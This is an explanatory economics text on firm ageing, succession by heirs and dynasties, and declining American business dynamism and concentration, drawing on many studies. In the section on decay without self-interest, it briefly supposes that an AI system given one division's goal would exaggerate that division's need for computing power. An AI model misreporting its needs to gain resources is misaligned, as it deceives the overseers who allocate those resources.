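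Olson's best-known evidence was that West Germany and Japan grew rapidly after 1945, when defeat and occupation had broken up many of their old interest groups, while Britain, long stable, grew slowly. But both defeated countries were also rebuilding, which would have produced fast growth anyway. Later statistical tests have given mixed results.

*Firm age and performance* (Loderer and Waelchli, 2010) applies the argument to firms. A department that improves the whole company does all the work but receives a small part of the gain, while a department that wins a bigger budget keeps most of the money. Factions that pursue their own budgets have had more time to form in older firms.

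The analogy is imperfect because a firm has owners who can dismiss a faction's leaders or sell its division, and a society does not. Loderer and Waelchli therefore expect rent-seeking mainly where shareholders have little control over managers. A faction in a competitive industry also has a reason to hold back, since it could bankrupt its own employer.

### Do firms get worse with age?

Loderer and Waelchli studied 10,930 companies on American stock exchanges between 1978 and 2004, comparing each firm's results as it aged with those of the typical firm in its industry. In one version of their estimates, return on assets (profit as a share of what a firm owns) fell by about 3.3 percentage points relative to the industry over the first 20 years after listing. Newly listed firms' sales grew about 17 percentage points faster than their industry's, but after nine years their growth was below the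 industry median.

The researchers checked several other explanations for the decline. Older firms have slightly older chief executives (CEOs), but profitability still fell with age after allowing for this, and it also fell in firms whose CEO had been in post for less than four years. Buyers might also prefer young firms, in which case weak young firms would disappear sooner than weak old ones, and old firms would look worse on average even if no firm ever declined. But profitability also fell with age among firms with above-average profits, where this effect should be weaker.

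Loderer and Waelchli blamed both rigid rules and rent-seeking for firms' decline with age. Compared with five years after listing, firms at thirty years had higher costs relative to sales, almost three more directors, and CEOs who earned about $64,000 more a year in 1978 dollars.

Loderer and Waelchli later reached a different conclusion with René Stulz. *Limited Managerial Attention and Corporate Aging* (2013) extended the data to 2009 and focused on Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in its accounts. A high q usually means that investors expect growth. Tobin's q fell by roughly 1% a year in firms that had been listed for more than five years, and only 30% of firms ever exceeded their highest q from their first four years on the market.

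Their explanation is that a CEO has limited time. Suppose she has L hours and spends e of them on new ideas, which pay A if she makes the right decisions, and the rest on the existing business, which pays B if she does. Her chances of being right are p(e) and r(L − e), and each extra hour improves them by less than the one before. If she earns a fixed share of the total, she will choose e so that

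p′(e) × A = r′(L − e) × B,

meaning that one more hour would be worth the same in either activity. As the firm turns its ideas into products, A falls and B rises, so she moves hours to the existing business. For example, if each chance rises with the square root of the hours spent, she splits her time equally when A and B are equal. Once B is twice A, she spends 80% of her time on the existing business. The firm then produces fewer new ideas, which lowers A further.

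To test this, they looked at changes that firms had not chosen. When American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, q fell more slowly with age in the firms those laws covered. This fits the theory, because a CEO who fears a takeover has to concentrate on current results. It fits poorly with the rent-seeking explanation, which implies that managers with more protection would let the firm decline. The decline in q was also slower after cuts in import tariffs exposed firms to more competition. It was faster in states that strictly enforced agreements preventing employees from joining a rival. These agreements make it harder for old firms to hire inventive people.

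The two studies agree on some facts about older firms but contradict each other on others.

| Older firms, compared with younger ones | Loderer and Waelchli | Loderer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and research spending | Lower | Lower |
| Boards | Larger | Larger |
| Production costs | Higher relative to sales | Lower per employee |
| CEO pay | Higher | Lower |
| Main explanation | Rigid rules and rent-seeking | Too little of the CEO's time for new ideas |

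The studies may conflict partly because the later one mostly compares older and younger firms in the same industry and year instead of following each firm over time. Its efficiency measures are also questionable. Production costs per employee can fall because a firm is overstaffed, and sales per dollar of assets, which also rose with age, can increase simply because accountants write down the value of old equipment. The later study therefore doesn't rule out decay. But it shows that a firm's growth prospects can fade even without greedy managers, and the published version, *Firm Rigidities and the Decline in Growth Opportunities*, treats the loss of flexibility as a side effect of running the existing business well.

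Other studies are similarly mixed. Coad, Segarra and Teruel found that Spanish manufacturers became steadily more productive with age between 1998 and 2006, but that older ones had lower expected growth and were less profitable than younger firms of the same size. According to *Profitability and the Lifecycle of Firms* (2010), which covers private as well as listed firms, profitability rises while firms are young, stays high and then slowly declines. In its model, profitability declines because more productive newcomers push up wages, so an old firm's profits can shrink without any decay inside it.

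The evidence that firms grow more slowly and invest less as they age is much stronger than the evidence that they get worse at their existing work. Slower growth doesn't necessarily make a firm more likely to fail. Loderer and colleagues found that a firm's chance of making a loss in a given year falls with age.

### Old firms with powerful friends

Utilities were the exception in Loderer and Waelchli's data, since their return on assets rose with age. The researchers suggest that older utilities may have more influence over their regulators.

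In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) combined records of all firms, workers and politicians in Italy from 1993 to 2014 to identify firms that employed politicians. Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to employ them, but much less likely to innovate. Firms that employed politicians survived longer and grew faster in staff and revenue, but not in productivity.

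Successful firms may simply attract politicians, so the researchers also used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just either side of a cut-off, such as firms whose politicians narrowly won an election and those whose politicians narrowly lost. This confirmed the result.

The study looks at firms' market position rather than their age, so it doesn't show that firms turn to politics as they grow old. It found that a firm can survive without being more productive than its rivals. In its model, political connections help a firm by easing bureaucratic and regulatory burdens. Industries with more connected firms also had worse business dynamism, so those connections may have harmed firms that stayed out of politics.

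### Hanson on rot

The economist Robin Hanson thinks decay extends well beyond office politics. In *Rot*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he argues that many complex systems become harder to change usefully as they adapt to their surroundings, until something newer replaces them.

Hanson's best example is software, which he wrote for nine years. Programmers build a large system from separate parts so that they can change one without touching the others. But when customers want a new feature or the hardware changes, programmers usually have to make matching changes in several parts, which then depend on each other. The next change is harder because it has to preserve those matches. A system of 10 parts has 45 pairs that could become linked in this way, and a system of 100 parts has 4,950. Reorganizing the system helps for a while,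 though Hanson says it works less well each time. Eventually the owners throw the system away and start again, even though code doesn't wear out.

Hanson thinks ageing brains, legal systems and firms decay in the same way. A small firm needs few formal procedures, but a large one accumulates them, and its marketing, design and manufacturing departments come to rely on each other's habits. Competition removes firms that have decayed. Government agencies face less competition, so he suspects that some decay without anybody noticing, like an army that hasn't fought a war for decades.

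Callard's strongest objection is that universities are among the oldest institutions in the world, yet she thinks their bureaucracy began to grow quickly only around 1970. If age alone caused decay, it should have set in centuries earlier. Hanson replied that universities had taken on more tasks and that many kinds of regulation increased at about the same time. If so, outside demands caused the growth, and an old university that faced none might have stayed sound.

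Hanson's own exceptions support that reading. Software for calculations with matrices (grids of numbers) still works decades later because mathematicians don't change the definition of a matrix. Rot in his sense is therefore a loss of the ability to adapt, and it requires a changing environment. Olson's theory predicts nearly the opposite, since stability gives interest groups time to accumulate. Even an organization in a perfectly steady market would be fully exposed to that problem.

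Hanson also relies heavily on analogy. He admitted that he couldn't properly explain why changes to software make its parts depend on each other, though he thought it was obvious to anyone who writes a lot of code. His main evidence that firms rot is that old firms grow more slowly and are less flexible, but this could also happen because they have already used their best ideas or filled their market.

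### Decay without self-interest

If an organization's members wanted nothing for themselves, nobody would lobby for the sunny floor or defend a useless department, and influence costs and Olson's sclerosis would mostly disappear. But members would still write rules, because each rule solves a real problem at the time, and still link one procedure to another. The CEO in the attention model isn't lazy or greedy either, since she works all her hours and her pay rises only when the firm does better.

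AI systems might lack careers and salaries but still compete for resources. A system instructed to maximize one division's results has a reason to exaggerate that division's need for computing power. Giving every system the organization's overall goal would remove that reason, if designers could do so reliably.

Accumulated complexity would be harder to avoid. An AI-run organization would keep many of its procedures as software, which is Hanson's best example of rot, and long-running AI agents may bring other kinds of decay. AI could make it much cheaper to rewrite old procedures. But other departments, customers and suppliers would depend on how the old ones worked, including their undocumented quirks, and a rewrite that missed a quirk could break something elsewhere.

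## Succession in firms, families and ruling dynasties

Accumulated rules and tangled procedures weaken an organization over decades, but a death can damage it in a day. Perpetual succession keeps the dead person's post open, but it can't ensure that anybody fills it well. If the organization depended on one person's judgement or authority, the successor may be less able or may want something different. Rivals for the post can also do harm by fighting over it, even if any of them would have done the job well.

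Comparing a firm's results before and after a change of leader doesn't reliably measure this damage. Boards often dismiss a CEO because the firm is already in trouble, and an ageing owner may wait for a good year before handing over to a son. Researchers therefore look for successions in which the timing or the choice of successor didn't depend on the firm's performance.

### When the founder dies

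In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2015) used Norwegian tax records to find companies whose majority owner had died. They followed 16,127 companies that started between 1999 and 2007, each with one person who owned more than half the shares and at least one employee at the end of its first year. In 205 of them, the majority owner died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide matched each of these with a company that started in the same year, looked similar at the time and did not lose its owner.

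The deaths reduced the companies' survival by about 25% and doubled their probability of bankruptcy. The bankruptcies matter because heirs might have chosen to close a business they didn't want, whereas a Norwegian bankruptcy means that creditors have taken control. Becker and Hvide expected a dip and then a recovery, but found no sign of recovery even four or five years later. A CEO's death did much more harm if the CEO had founded the company, so the disruption of changing leaders can't be the whole explanation. Companies in which a relative already owned shares did better, though there were few of them.

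This study has several versions, so different numbers circulate. An earlier one, summarized in Becker and Hvide's *Do entrepreneurs matter*, covered 341 deaths and found 20% lower survival after two years. The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), uses nearly 1,500 deaths. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, it draws on 73,000 firms and counts anyone who held at least 10% of the shares at the start. In this version, small start-ups tend to close after a founder's death, while larger ones mostly survive but lose about 60% of their sales.

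Companies seem to depend less on their founders over time, though it is unclear how quickly this happens. The 2015 version found large effects in companies up to seven years old and weaker effects in older ones, but Monash University reports that even companies more than eight years old suffered a major setback. The 2015 version also found no effect in the largest fifth of its companies, which had more than about eight employees. Becker and Hvide caution that these companies may have varied too much for an effect to show.

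Other evidence suggests that a large company can do without its founder. Becker and Hvide cite a study of 53 American listed companies in which share prices fell on average when a senior manager died, but rose when the dead CEO was also the founder. Investors apparently thought those founders had stayed too long. Becker and Hvide also cite a study of 156 fast-growing companies that raised venture funding and later went public. Almost none changed their line of business in between, although their managers changed often.

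### Heirs and hired managers

A family that controls a firm usually has to choose between a relative and an outsider as the next CEO. *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2006) covers 335 changes of CEO at American listed companies that had a large shareholder or a founding family still involved. In 122 cases the new CEO was related by blood or marriage to the old one, to the founder or to a large shareholder. Within three years, return on assets in these firms was 14% lower than in firms that chose an unrelated CEO. That gap is relative, so if firms with an unrelated CEO earned 10% on their assets, firms with a related CEO would earn about 8.6%.

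The relatives' education accounted for most of the difference. In the 54 firms whose new family CEO had not attended a selective college, return on assets was about 25% lower than under unrelated CEOs. Firms run by relatives who had attended selective colleges showed no such gap. Family ties therefore seem to harm firms mainly by letting weaker candidates become CEO.

Pérez-González's sample contains only companies that were still listed in 1994, so he can't tell whether weak heirs cause firms to fail. A company that an heir took over in 1982 and ruined by 1990 would be missing from the sample.

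Families also choose when to keep control. To account for this, *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2006) used the sex of the departing CEO's first child, which families do not plan. It covered 5,334 successions at Danish companies between 1994 and 2002, a third of which went to a relative. A relative took over in 39% of cases when the first child was a boy and 29.4% when it was a girl. The two groups of firms were similar in size, age and profitability, and their departing CEOs had similar numbers of children and divorces.

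If the sex of the first child affects profits only through the choice of successor, any difference in profits between the groups must come from the extra 9.6% of firms in which a son's birth led to a family succession. Return on assets fell by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points more in the firms with a first-born boy. The effect of a family succession is therefore roughly

(0.8 to 1.2 points) ÷ 0.096 ≈ 8 to 12 points.

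The average firm in the study earned only 6.5% on its assets, so an effect of this size would wipe out its profit. The method is imprecise, and it describes only families whose choice depended on whether their first child was a boy, not those that would have picked a talented daughter anyway. Bennedsen and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a family succession lowers the return on assets by at least four percentage points. A simple comparison of firms shows a drop of only about one point, probably because relatives tend to take over when prospects are good.

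Their study also found that, among the less profitable half of firms, those with a family CEO were more likely to go bankrupt or into liquidation. The lower profits under family CEOs therefore don't seem to come from taking fewer risks, which should make firms fail less often. A poor succession can apparently end a firm, at least if the firm was already earning little.

Later research on management suggests a similar pattern. VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management* describes a survey of more than 2,700 firms that extended this work to emerging economies, which had lacked such records.

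### Choosing a son

Some Japanese business families widen their choice of successors by adopting adults. A family without a suitable son can adopt a man, often a promising manager who also marries a daughter, and he takes the family name and eventually takes over the firm. Many of Japan's oldest family firms have done this. Japan registered 80,790 adoptions in 2000, and 98% were of adults.

Suzuki, the car and motorcycle maker, has had four such leaders in a row. Osamu Matsuda, a bank employee, married into the Suzuki family in 1958, took its name and became president in 1978. He later passed over his own son in favour of his son-in-law, Hirotaka Ono. But Ono died early, and Osamu Suzuki had to return as CEO at 77.

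In *Adoptive expectations* (2013), Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues took almost all the non-financial companies that were listed on Japanese stock exchanges between 1949 and 1970 and followed them until 2000. They compared return on assets in the two years before and after 425 successions. The table gives the change relative to firms in which the family kept its shares but hired a professional manager.

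| Who took over | Successions | Change in return on assets, relative to a hired manager | Average time in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological heir | 242 | +0.8 points | 18.7 years |
| Adopted son or son-in-law | 42 | +3.0 points | 18.4 years |
| Hired manager, family keeps its shares | 81 | – | 6.3 years |
| Family sells its shares and leaves | 60 | +1.2 points | – |

The companies earned an average of 4.6% on their assets, so three points is a large difference. In 22 of the 42 cases, the family had a biological son and passed over him. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the practice helps firms even when families don't use it, because a son who knows his father could replace him works harder. That might explain why biological heirs beat hired managers in Japan but lose to them in Denmark and the United States.

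Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, doubt much of this. They checked the seven heirs whom Mehrotra and colleagues name as examples and found that four, including Ono, were sons-in-law whom the family never adopted. The other three adoptions predated the study period. They argue that adult adoption remains common in Japan largely because it reduces inheritance tax, so the real advantage may be arranged marriage. But a family can threaten to replace a son by marriage only if it has an unmarried daughter who will agree to the match.

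They also think cause and effect may run the other way, because leaving one's own family for another is hard to undo and an able man will therefore prefer to marry into a thriving business. Mehrotra and colleagues left out 117 successions that came within seven years of a previous one, without giving a reason or checking whether this affected the result. The sample has only 42 adopted sons and sons-in-law, so a few cases could matter a good deal. It seems safe to say that a wider choice of heirs helps, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

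### The 30% claim

Advisers to family firms often warn that only 30% of these firms survive to the second generation. The figure comes from *Keeping the Family Business Healthy* (1987), in which the business professor John Ward traced 200 Illinois manufacturers from 1924 to 1984.

Ward counted a generation as thirty years, and his 30% refers to firms that lasted *through* the second generation, or about sixty years. People who say "to the second generation" imply about half that lifespan. By 1984, 80% of the firms had disappeared, 13% still belonged to the same family, 5% belonged to outsiders and 2% had gone public. The 7% that had been sold or gone public count as losses to the family, although they were still operating and the sellers may have been pleased.

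Ward's firms survived at a higher rate than listed companies. If 20% of a group survives for sixty years, the average hazard is about 2.7% a year. At 5.8%, the lower estimate for listed companies from Daepp and colleagues, only 3% would survive that long. The comparison favours the Illinois firms, since Ward chose established manufacturers and listed companies can disappear simply through a merger. But the 30% figure is no reason to think that family firms are especially fragile. It also doesn't show why firms failed, and the sixty years included the Great Depression. A list of names can't distinguish a firm ruined by an incompetent heir from one that failed because demand for its products collapsed.

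### Do dynasties decline by generations?

The idea that heirs waste what founders build is much older than business research. In the *Muqaddimah* (1377), the North African historian Ibn Khaldun made it into a theory of states. He thought a group wins power through *asabiyya*, the solidarity of people who have shared hardship and will fight for one another. The founders' children remember that hardship but grow up with wealth at a settled court. The grandchildren have forgotten it. They depend on hired soldiers and on taxes that rise to pay for their luxuries, until a tougher group from the edge of the state replaces them. He counted forty years to a generation, so he thought a dynasty would rarely last more than three generations, or about 120 years.

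In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied how succession could endanger a reigning king. If a king has no successor, his nobles have little reason to stay loyal, because he can't reward them after his death. But if he names a powerful brother as his successor, the brother has the means and a motive to overthrow him. Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, reduces both dangers, since the heir is usually young enough to wait.

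Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer monarchs in states that used primogeniture than in states with other rules, such as election by the nobles. Already stable states may have found it easier to adopt primogeniture, which would exaggerate its benefit. In *Leader Succession and Civil War* (2020), they therefore looked at monarchs who died naturally. Civil war became considerably more likely after such deaths, but hereditary succession reduced the risk.

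Choosing a ruler by birth order helped prevent wars between heirs. A mediocre eldest son was often better for a kingdom than a war between three talented princes. Firms don't need birth order to prevent a war, because shareholders can vote and a court can enforce the result. A firm that follows the rule anyway gets a weaker leader and little benefit, which may explain why handing power to a son made Danish firms less profitable.

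Studies disagree on whether old states are at greater risk than young ones, as they would be if Ibn Khaldun's cycle were a general law. Few states would then last far beyond 120 years. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires fitted a constant risk of ending, roughly 0.45% a year at any age. The mean lifespan was about 220 years and the half-life about 150. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, used records of several hundred premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off.

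The larger study is probably the better guide, since 41 lifespans are too few to rule out a moderate rise in risk with age. It supports Ibn Khaldun in part, because states did become more vulnerable as they aged. But the risk kept rising well past his third generation, and the explanations Scheffer and colleagues suggest, such as environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity, don't depend on heirs getting worse. Neither study tracks ruling families, and a state can outlive several dynasties. Most successions did not end a state. If reigns averaged twenty years, an empire of average length in Arbesman's data had about eleven rulers.

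### How often does succession end a firm?

Large companies change leaders far more often than kingdoms did. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an average tenure between 1992 and 2004 of 5.5 years for S&P 500 CEOs without a controlling stake and 13.4 years for those with one. Those tenures imply that in a typical year about 18% of companies in the first group and 7% in the second change CEO. CEO turnover among large companies accelerated in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025).

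If a firm changes its leader every *τ* years, and each change has a probability *q* of ending the firm, the chance of getting through *T* years of successions is

(1 − *q*)^(*T*/*τ*).

Suppose each succession has a 5% chance (*q*) of ending the firm. A company with a new CEO every 5.5 years faces about 18 successions in a century and has a 39% chance of surviving them all. A family firm whose heirs each stay for 18.7 years faces about five and has a 76% chance. Both chances are far above the 0.3% of listed companies that would last a century at a constant annual hazard of 5.8%. A 5% risk at every succession would therefore account for only about a sixth of listed companies' annual hazard.

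The real risk of outright failure is probably lower. Bankruptcies and liquidations make up about 8% of listed companies' recorded exits, or roughly 0.5% of companies a year. That adds up to about 2.6% over a 5.5-year tenure, which would be the risk per succession only if a change of CEO caused all of those failures. Some of the database's unexplained exits were presumably failures too, so 2.6% isn't a strict upper limit.

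The Japanese data also suggest a low risk. Mehrotra and colleagues counted 915 transfers of control away from a founder or heir between 1962 and 2000, while only 126 of all the companies they followed left the stock market between 1970 and 2000. Even if a transfer had caused every departure, about six in seven transfers would not have led to one. But Japanese companies rarely left the market for any reason in those decades, so the share of transfers that lead to a departure might be higher elsewhere.

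Founders' deaths are much more dangerous to a firm, but they are rare. Becker and Hvide found a 25% fall in survival among 205 companies whose founders died. That amounts to about 50 extra closures, or 0.3% of the 16,127 companies they followed. Most young firms that close have a founder who is still alive.

An aging owner with no suitable heir may sell to a competitor, and the firm then appears in the statistics as a merger. Mergers and acquisitions are the largest recorded cause of exit among listed companies, but the records don't include the seller's reasons, so sales caused by succession problems are hard to count. Such sales may be common among small private firms, whose owners can't simply hire a new CEO and sell their shares on an exchange. Succession could therefore explain a substantial part of firm mortality even if it causes few failures.

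An AI manager would not remove this cause. Replacing the model that runs a firm would be a kind of succession, and a human owner would still grow old and have to decide who gets the firm.

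## Whether creative destruction has weakened since 1980

Heirs, managers and tangled procedures can all weaken a firm, but Schumpeter thought the main danger came from competitors with better products and methods. Many economists think this danger has faded in the United States since about 1980. If they are right, leading firms may already be keeping their positions for longer, without any help from AI. These economists rely on several measures that don't always move together, and some of the measures are poor guides to whether large firms lose their lead.

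### What economists measure

Business dynamism is the rate at which firms enter and exit and jobs move between them. The U.S. Census Bureau calculates the entry rate for workplaces by dividing the number that opened during a year by the average number open in that year and the year before. If a town starts with 100 workplaces, gains 12 and loses 8, it ends the year with 104. The average is 102, so the entry rate is 11.8% and the exit rate is 7.8%. Job reallocation is the number of jobs that growing firms create plus the number that shrinking firms cut. If one firm hires 100 people and another dismisses 100, total employment stays the same, but 200 jobs count as reallocated.

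Other measures describe the largest firms. Concentration is their share of sales or assets, nationally or in a local market. A markup is the amount by which a firm's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. The displacement rate is the chance that a leading firm drops out of its industry's top group within a given period. The displacement rate comes closest to what Schumpeter had in mind, because hundreds of cafés can open and close in a city every year while the same bank dominates local banking for decades.

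### Fewer start-ups, then a partial recovery

*Declining Business Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2016) reviews several decades of change using data on every American firm with employees. The startup rate fell clearly, and the exit rate fell more slowly. The paper also describes a long decline in young firms' importance as employers.

Job reallocation also fell, and Decker and colleagues examined why in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020). They found that firms were responding less to differences in productivity. The differences themselves had widened within industries, so the fall did not happen because firms' fortunes had become more alike. As a hypothetical example, a firm that became 10% more productive than its rivals might once have hired 6% more staff, and now hires only 4% more. Workers then move to the best firms more slowly, even though there is as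 much to gain from moving. Among young high-tech firms, the response after 2000 was about two thirds of its 1990s peak, and only about half in manufacturing. They infer that something has made it harder for firms to grow and shrink.

The number of people trying to start businesses has risen sharply since 2020. Americans filed a record 5.5 million applications in 2023. Nearly 1.8 million came from businesses very likely to hire employees, 37% more than in 2019, according to Fikri and Newman of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. Newman and Fikri found a much smaller rise in actual start-ups in 2021. New firms made up 8.9% of all firms that year, the highest share since the Great Recession, but their number was only about 5% higher than before the pandemic. The Census Bureau counts from one March to the next, so the 2021 figure misses most of the later applications.

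The Census Bureau's latest annual data, announced in *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025), cover 1978 to 2023. According to Poleg, who charts the series in *Data Dashboard*, new workplaces were still a smaller share of the total in 2023 than in the late 1970s, so the recovery since 2020 is incomplete. It also consists mostly of small firms and is too recent to show whether any of them will threaten an industry's leaders.

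### Leaders keep their places for longer

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, measured that threat directly by calculating the chance that one of the four largest firms by sales in an American industry would no longer be in the top four after four years. They found that this displacement rate rose from 1970, then fell sharply after 2000. Bessen (2023) reports in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* that by 2023 the rate was half its 2000 level.

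For banks, the four-year displacement rate fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s. If each rate stayed constant, half of the leading banks would leave the top four within about 17 years at the earlier rate and 26 years at the later one. Leading banks became substantially more secure, but even at the later rate, a leading bank would have only about a 7% chance of staying in the top four for a century.

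The measure is crude in some ways. A firm that slips from fourth place to fifth counts as displaced, though it may have lost little power, and a firm that stays in the top four may have done so by improving faster than its rivals. Still, start-up rates were already falling in the 1980s and 1990s while leaders were becoming less secure, so a shortage of new firms can't have been the main influence on leaders' security in those decades.

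Market leaders in Europe don't seem to have become much more secure. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, an OECD study of 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019, found that leaders' positions stayed about as open to challenge overall, with some signs of declining dynamism. Its results aren't directly comparable with Bessen's because it used different measures, including how often leaders kept their rank and how much market shares moved, and treated companies in the same business group as linked.

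### A century of concentration

Some of the change that people describe as recent began much earlier. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax records to trace the share of corporate assets held by the largest 1% of American corporations. The table shows averages for selected decades.

| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
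| All corporations | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |

David Autor and colleagues used census data to show that concentration had risen within American industries since the 1980s, and argued that the most productive "superstar" firms were winning a larger share of sales. The longer record suggests that this rise continued an older trend. Manufacturing became concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services and trade mostly afterwards. In *Business Concentration around the World*, Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026) found that sales became more concentrated in ten market economies over the past century, but employment mostly did not. Large firms were therefore selling more without hiring proportionally more people.

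The top 1% is a broad group, made up of about 58,000 of the 5.8 million corporations in the United States in 2010. Even the top 0.1%, whose share of assets rose from 47% in the early 1930s to 88% in 2018, contained about 5,800. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of a few giants, such as the 20 largest firms, tend to find weaker trends. This may explain why Gutierrez and Philippon concluded in *Fading Stars* that American superstar firms had become neither larger nor more productive over 60 years. They also found that these firms' contribution to national productivity growth had fallen by more than a third since 2000, which does not fit easily with the view that concentration is simply a reward for efficiency.

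Concentration and the displacement of leading firms can also rise together, as they did between the 1970s and the 1990s. Large firms as a group gained market share, while individual leaders lost their places to other firms more often.

### Is there less choice in any one town?

National concentration can rise while customers gain more choice. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter argue that this has happened in the United States because large firms have expanded into more places. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent hardware shop, and a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade. The largest firm's national share rises from 10% to 50%. But in each town the leading shop's share falls from 100% to 50%, and customers have two shops to choose from instead of one.

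The result depends on how researchers define a market. A county may be too large to treat as one market for groceries and too small for furniture, and Kwon and colleagues warn that product markets are hard to define as well. Lower local concentration also doesn't necessarily mean that large firms have less power. Customers in the ten towns are better off, but one head office now decides wages, suppliers and opening hours in all of them. Having half of the country's hardware sales may also give the company more influence if it lobbies the national government.

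### The dispute over markups

Economists often prefer markups to concentration as a sign of market power, because a market with a few large firms can still be competitive. A markup is the percentage by which a product's price exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit. Estimated American markups have risen since the 1980s, but researchers have to infer that cost from company accounts by deciding which expenses rise with output. Suppose a firm sells a product for $150 and spends, per unit, $100 on materials and labour and $30 on marketing and software. Its markup is 50% if the $30 is overhead, and about 15% if the $30 is part of the cost of each sale. A shift in spending towards marketing and software could therefore look like growing market power.

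Even if markups have risen, they don't seem to have caused the fall in dynamism. Albrecht and Decker tested whether dynamism fell most in the industries where markups rose most, as it should have if markups were the cause. They found no such pattern across several measures of both, and if anything the relationship ran the other way. Bessen and colleagues likewise found that leaders with higher markups were more likely to lose their place. Schumpeter would probably have expected this, since high profits give rivals a reason to challenge them.

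Profits also fit poorly with a simple story of growing market power. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in profit as a share of sales over the century in which concentration rose. That share fell gradually between the 1940s and the 1980s and has risen slightly since.

### Four explanations

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute the decline in business dynamism to a slowdown in the spread of knowledge from leading firms to their rivals. In the model behind *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism*, two firms compete in each market by innovating step by step. The firm that is behind can catch up through its own research or by learning from the leader. When learning from the leader becomes harder, the gap grows, the weaker firm has less reason to innovate, and so does the leader, because its rival is no longer close behind. Akcigit and Ates fitted a model of this kind to American data,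 changed one possible cause at a time, and found that slower diffusion of knowledge reproduced the observed changes best. The test compares only the causes they included, and the model can't identify what made knowledge harder to copy.

Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania attribute the fall in the rate of firm entry to slower growth in the labour force. If average firm size stays the same and the number of workers grows by 2% a year, the number of firms must also grow by 2%. If 8% of firms exit each year, 10% must be new. If labour-force growth falls to 0.5%, only 8.5% need to be new. Firms then become older on average. Older firms tend to be larger and less likely to close, so concentration rises and the exit rate eventually falls too.

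Slower labour-force growth is a good explanation for the fall in start-ups, because it doesn't require firms to behave differently and it predicts the smaller fall in exits. But it doesn't explain why young high-tech firms became less responsive, since having fewer young firms wouldn't change how each one reacts. It also predicts that leaders would become steadily safer as labour-force growth slowed after the 1970s, but their displacement rate kept rising until about 2000.

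Thomas Philippon argues that American competition authorities became too lenient. Bessen (2022), in *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000*, replies that dominant firms have bought other companies less often since the late 1990s, as their positions became safer. According to Michel's summary for the innovation-policy organization SSTI, purchases by the top four firms in an industry peaked in the mid-1990s and then stayed at about 0.6 a year. Lobbying didn't explain the leaders' persistence either.

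The number of acquisitions is a weak test, though. A leader needs to buy only the one small company that would have displaced it, as killer acquisitions in the drug industry suggest, and that purchase adds no more to the total than any other. Lenient authorities can also tolerate conduct that involves no merger, such as locking in customers. The European evidence mildly supports Philippon, who thinks competition policy stayed stricter there. His account can't easily explain why concentration rose during decades of much tougher American enforcement after the Second World War, but that is a different question from why displacement fell after 2000.

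### How software might protect leaders

Bessen's explanation is that large firms built software for themselves that smaller rivals couldn't match. He estimates that firms spend about $240 billion a year writing internal software or hiring others to write it. Walmart's systems, for example, manage more than 100,000 items in each store. Older chain stores kept costs low by selling the same goods everywhere, so independent shops could compete by knowing their neighbourhoods. Walmart's software shares sales information between stores but lets each manager adjust to local demand, so the company combines low costs with variety.

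A rival would have to copy the software together with the data and the way work is organized. In the past, leading firms often licensed their technology, or employees took it with them when they left. Bessen thinks both now happen less, which would be one reason for the slower diffusion in Akcigit and Ates's model.

To test this, Bessen and colleagues compared how much top firms and second-tier firms invested in several areas. The gaps in acquisitions, scale, research spending and lobbying did not change when displacement fell, but the gap in software widened as top firms' spending soared around 2000. They estimate that software accounts for most of the decline in displacement. The same pattern could arise without software causing the decline if well-managed firms both write better software and are better at keeping their lead. Bessen says econometric tests make a causal link plausible, and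 the team's more cautious wording is that the relationship "appears" to be causal.

Bessen classifies 45% of industries, which account for 71% of revenue, as software-intensive. This excludes industries whose main product is software. His account could therefore apply to much of the economy, though it can't explain why manufacturing became concentrated before the 1970s. In both periods, concentration may have risen because of investments that pay off only at large scale, first in factories and later in software.

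The protection isn't inevitable. Amazon turned its internal computing systems into a service that anyone could rent, and Bessen cites evidence that such cloud services help productive start-ups grow. He would like competition authorities to more often require dominant firms to license their code or share data.

Software and slower diffusion seem to best explain why leading firms have been more secure since 2000, while slower labour-force growth best explains the long fall in start-ups. Antitrust remains a possible contributor. The trends began at different times, so they need not share a single cause.

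### Why index tenure seemed to shrink

The claims that leaders have become safer and that large companies spend ever less time in the S&P 500 seem to conflict mostly because they describe different periods. Turnover in the index was high in the late 1990s, when consultants were extrapolating the trend toward shorter stays, but it had fallen by more than half by 2018–2020. The displacement rate within industries also rose until about 2000 and then fell. Michel adds that turnover among the 100 largest firms had dropped to lows last seen in the 1970s.

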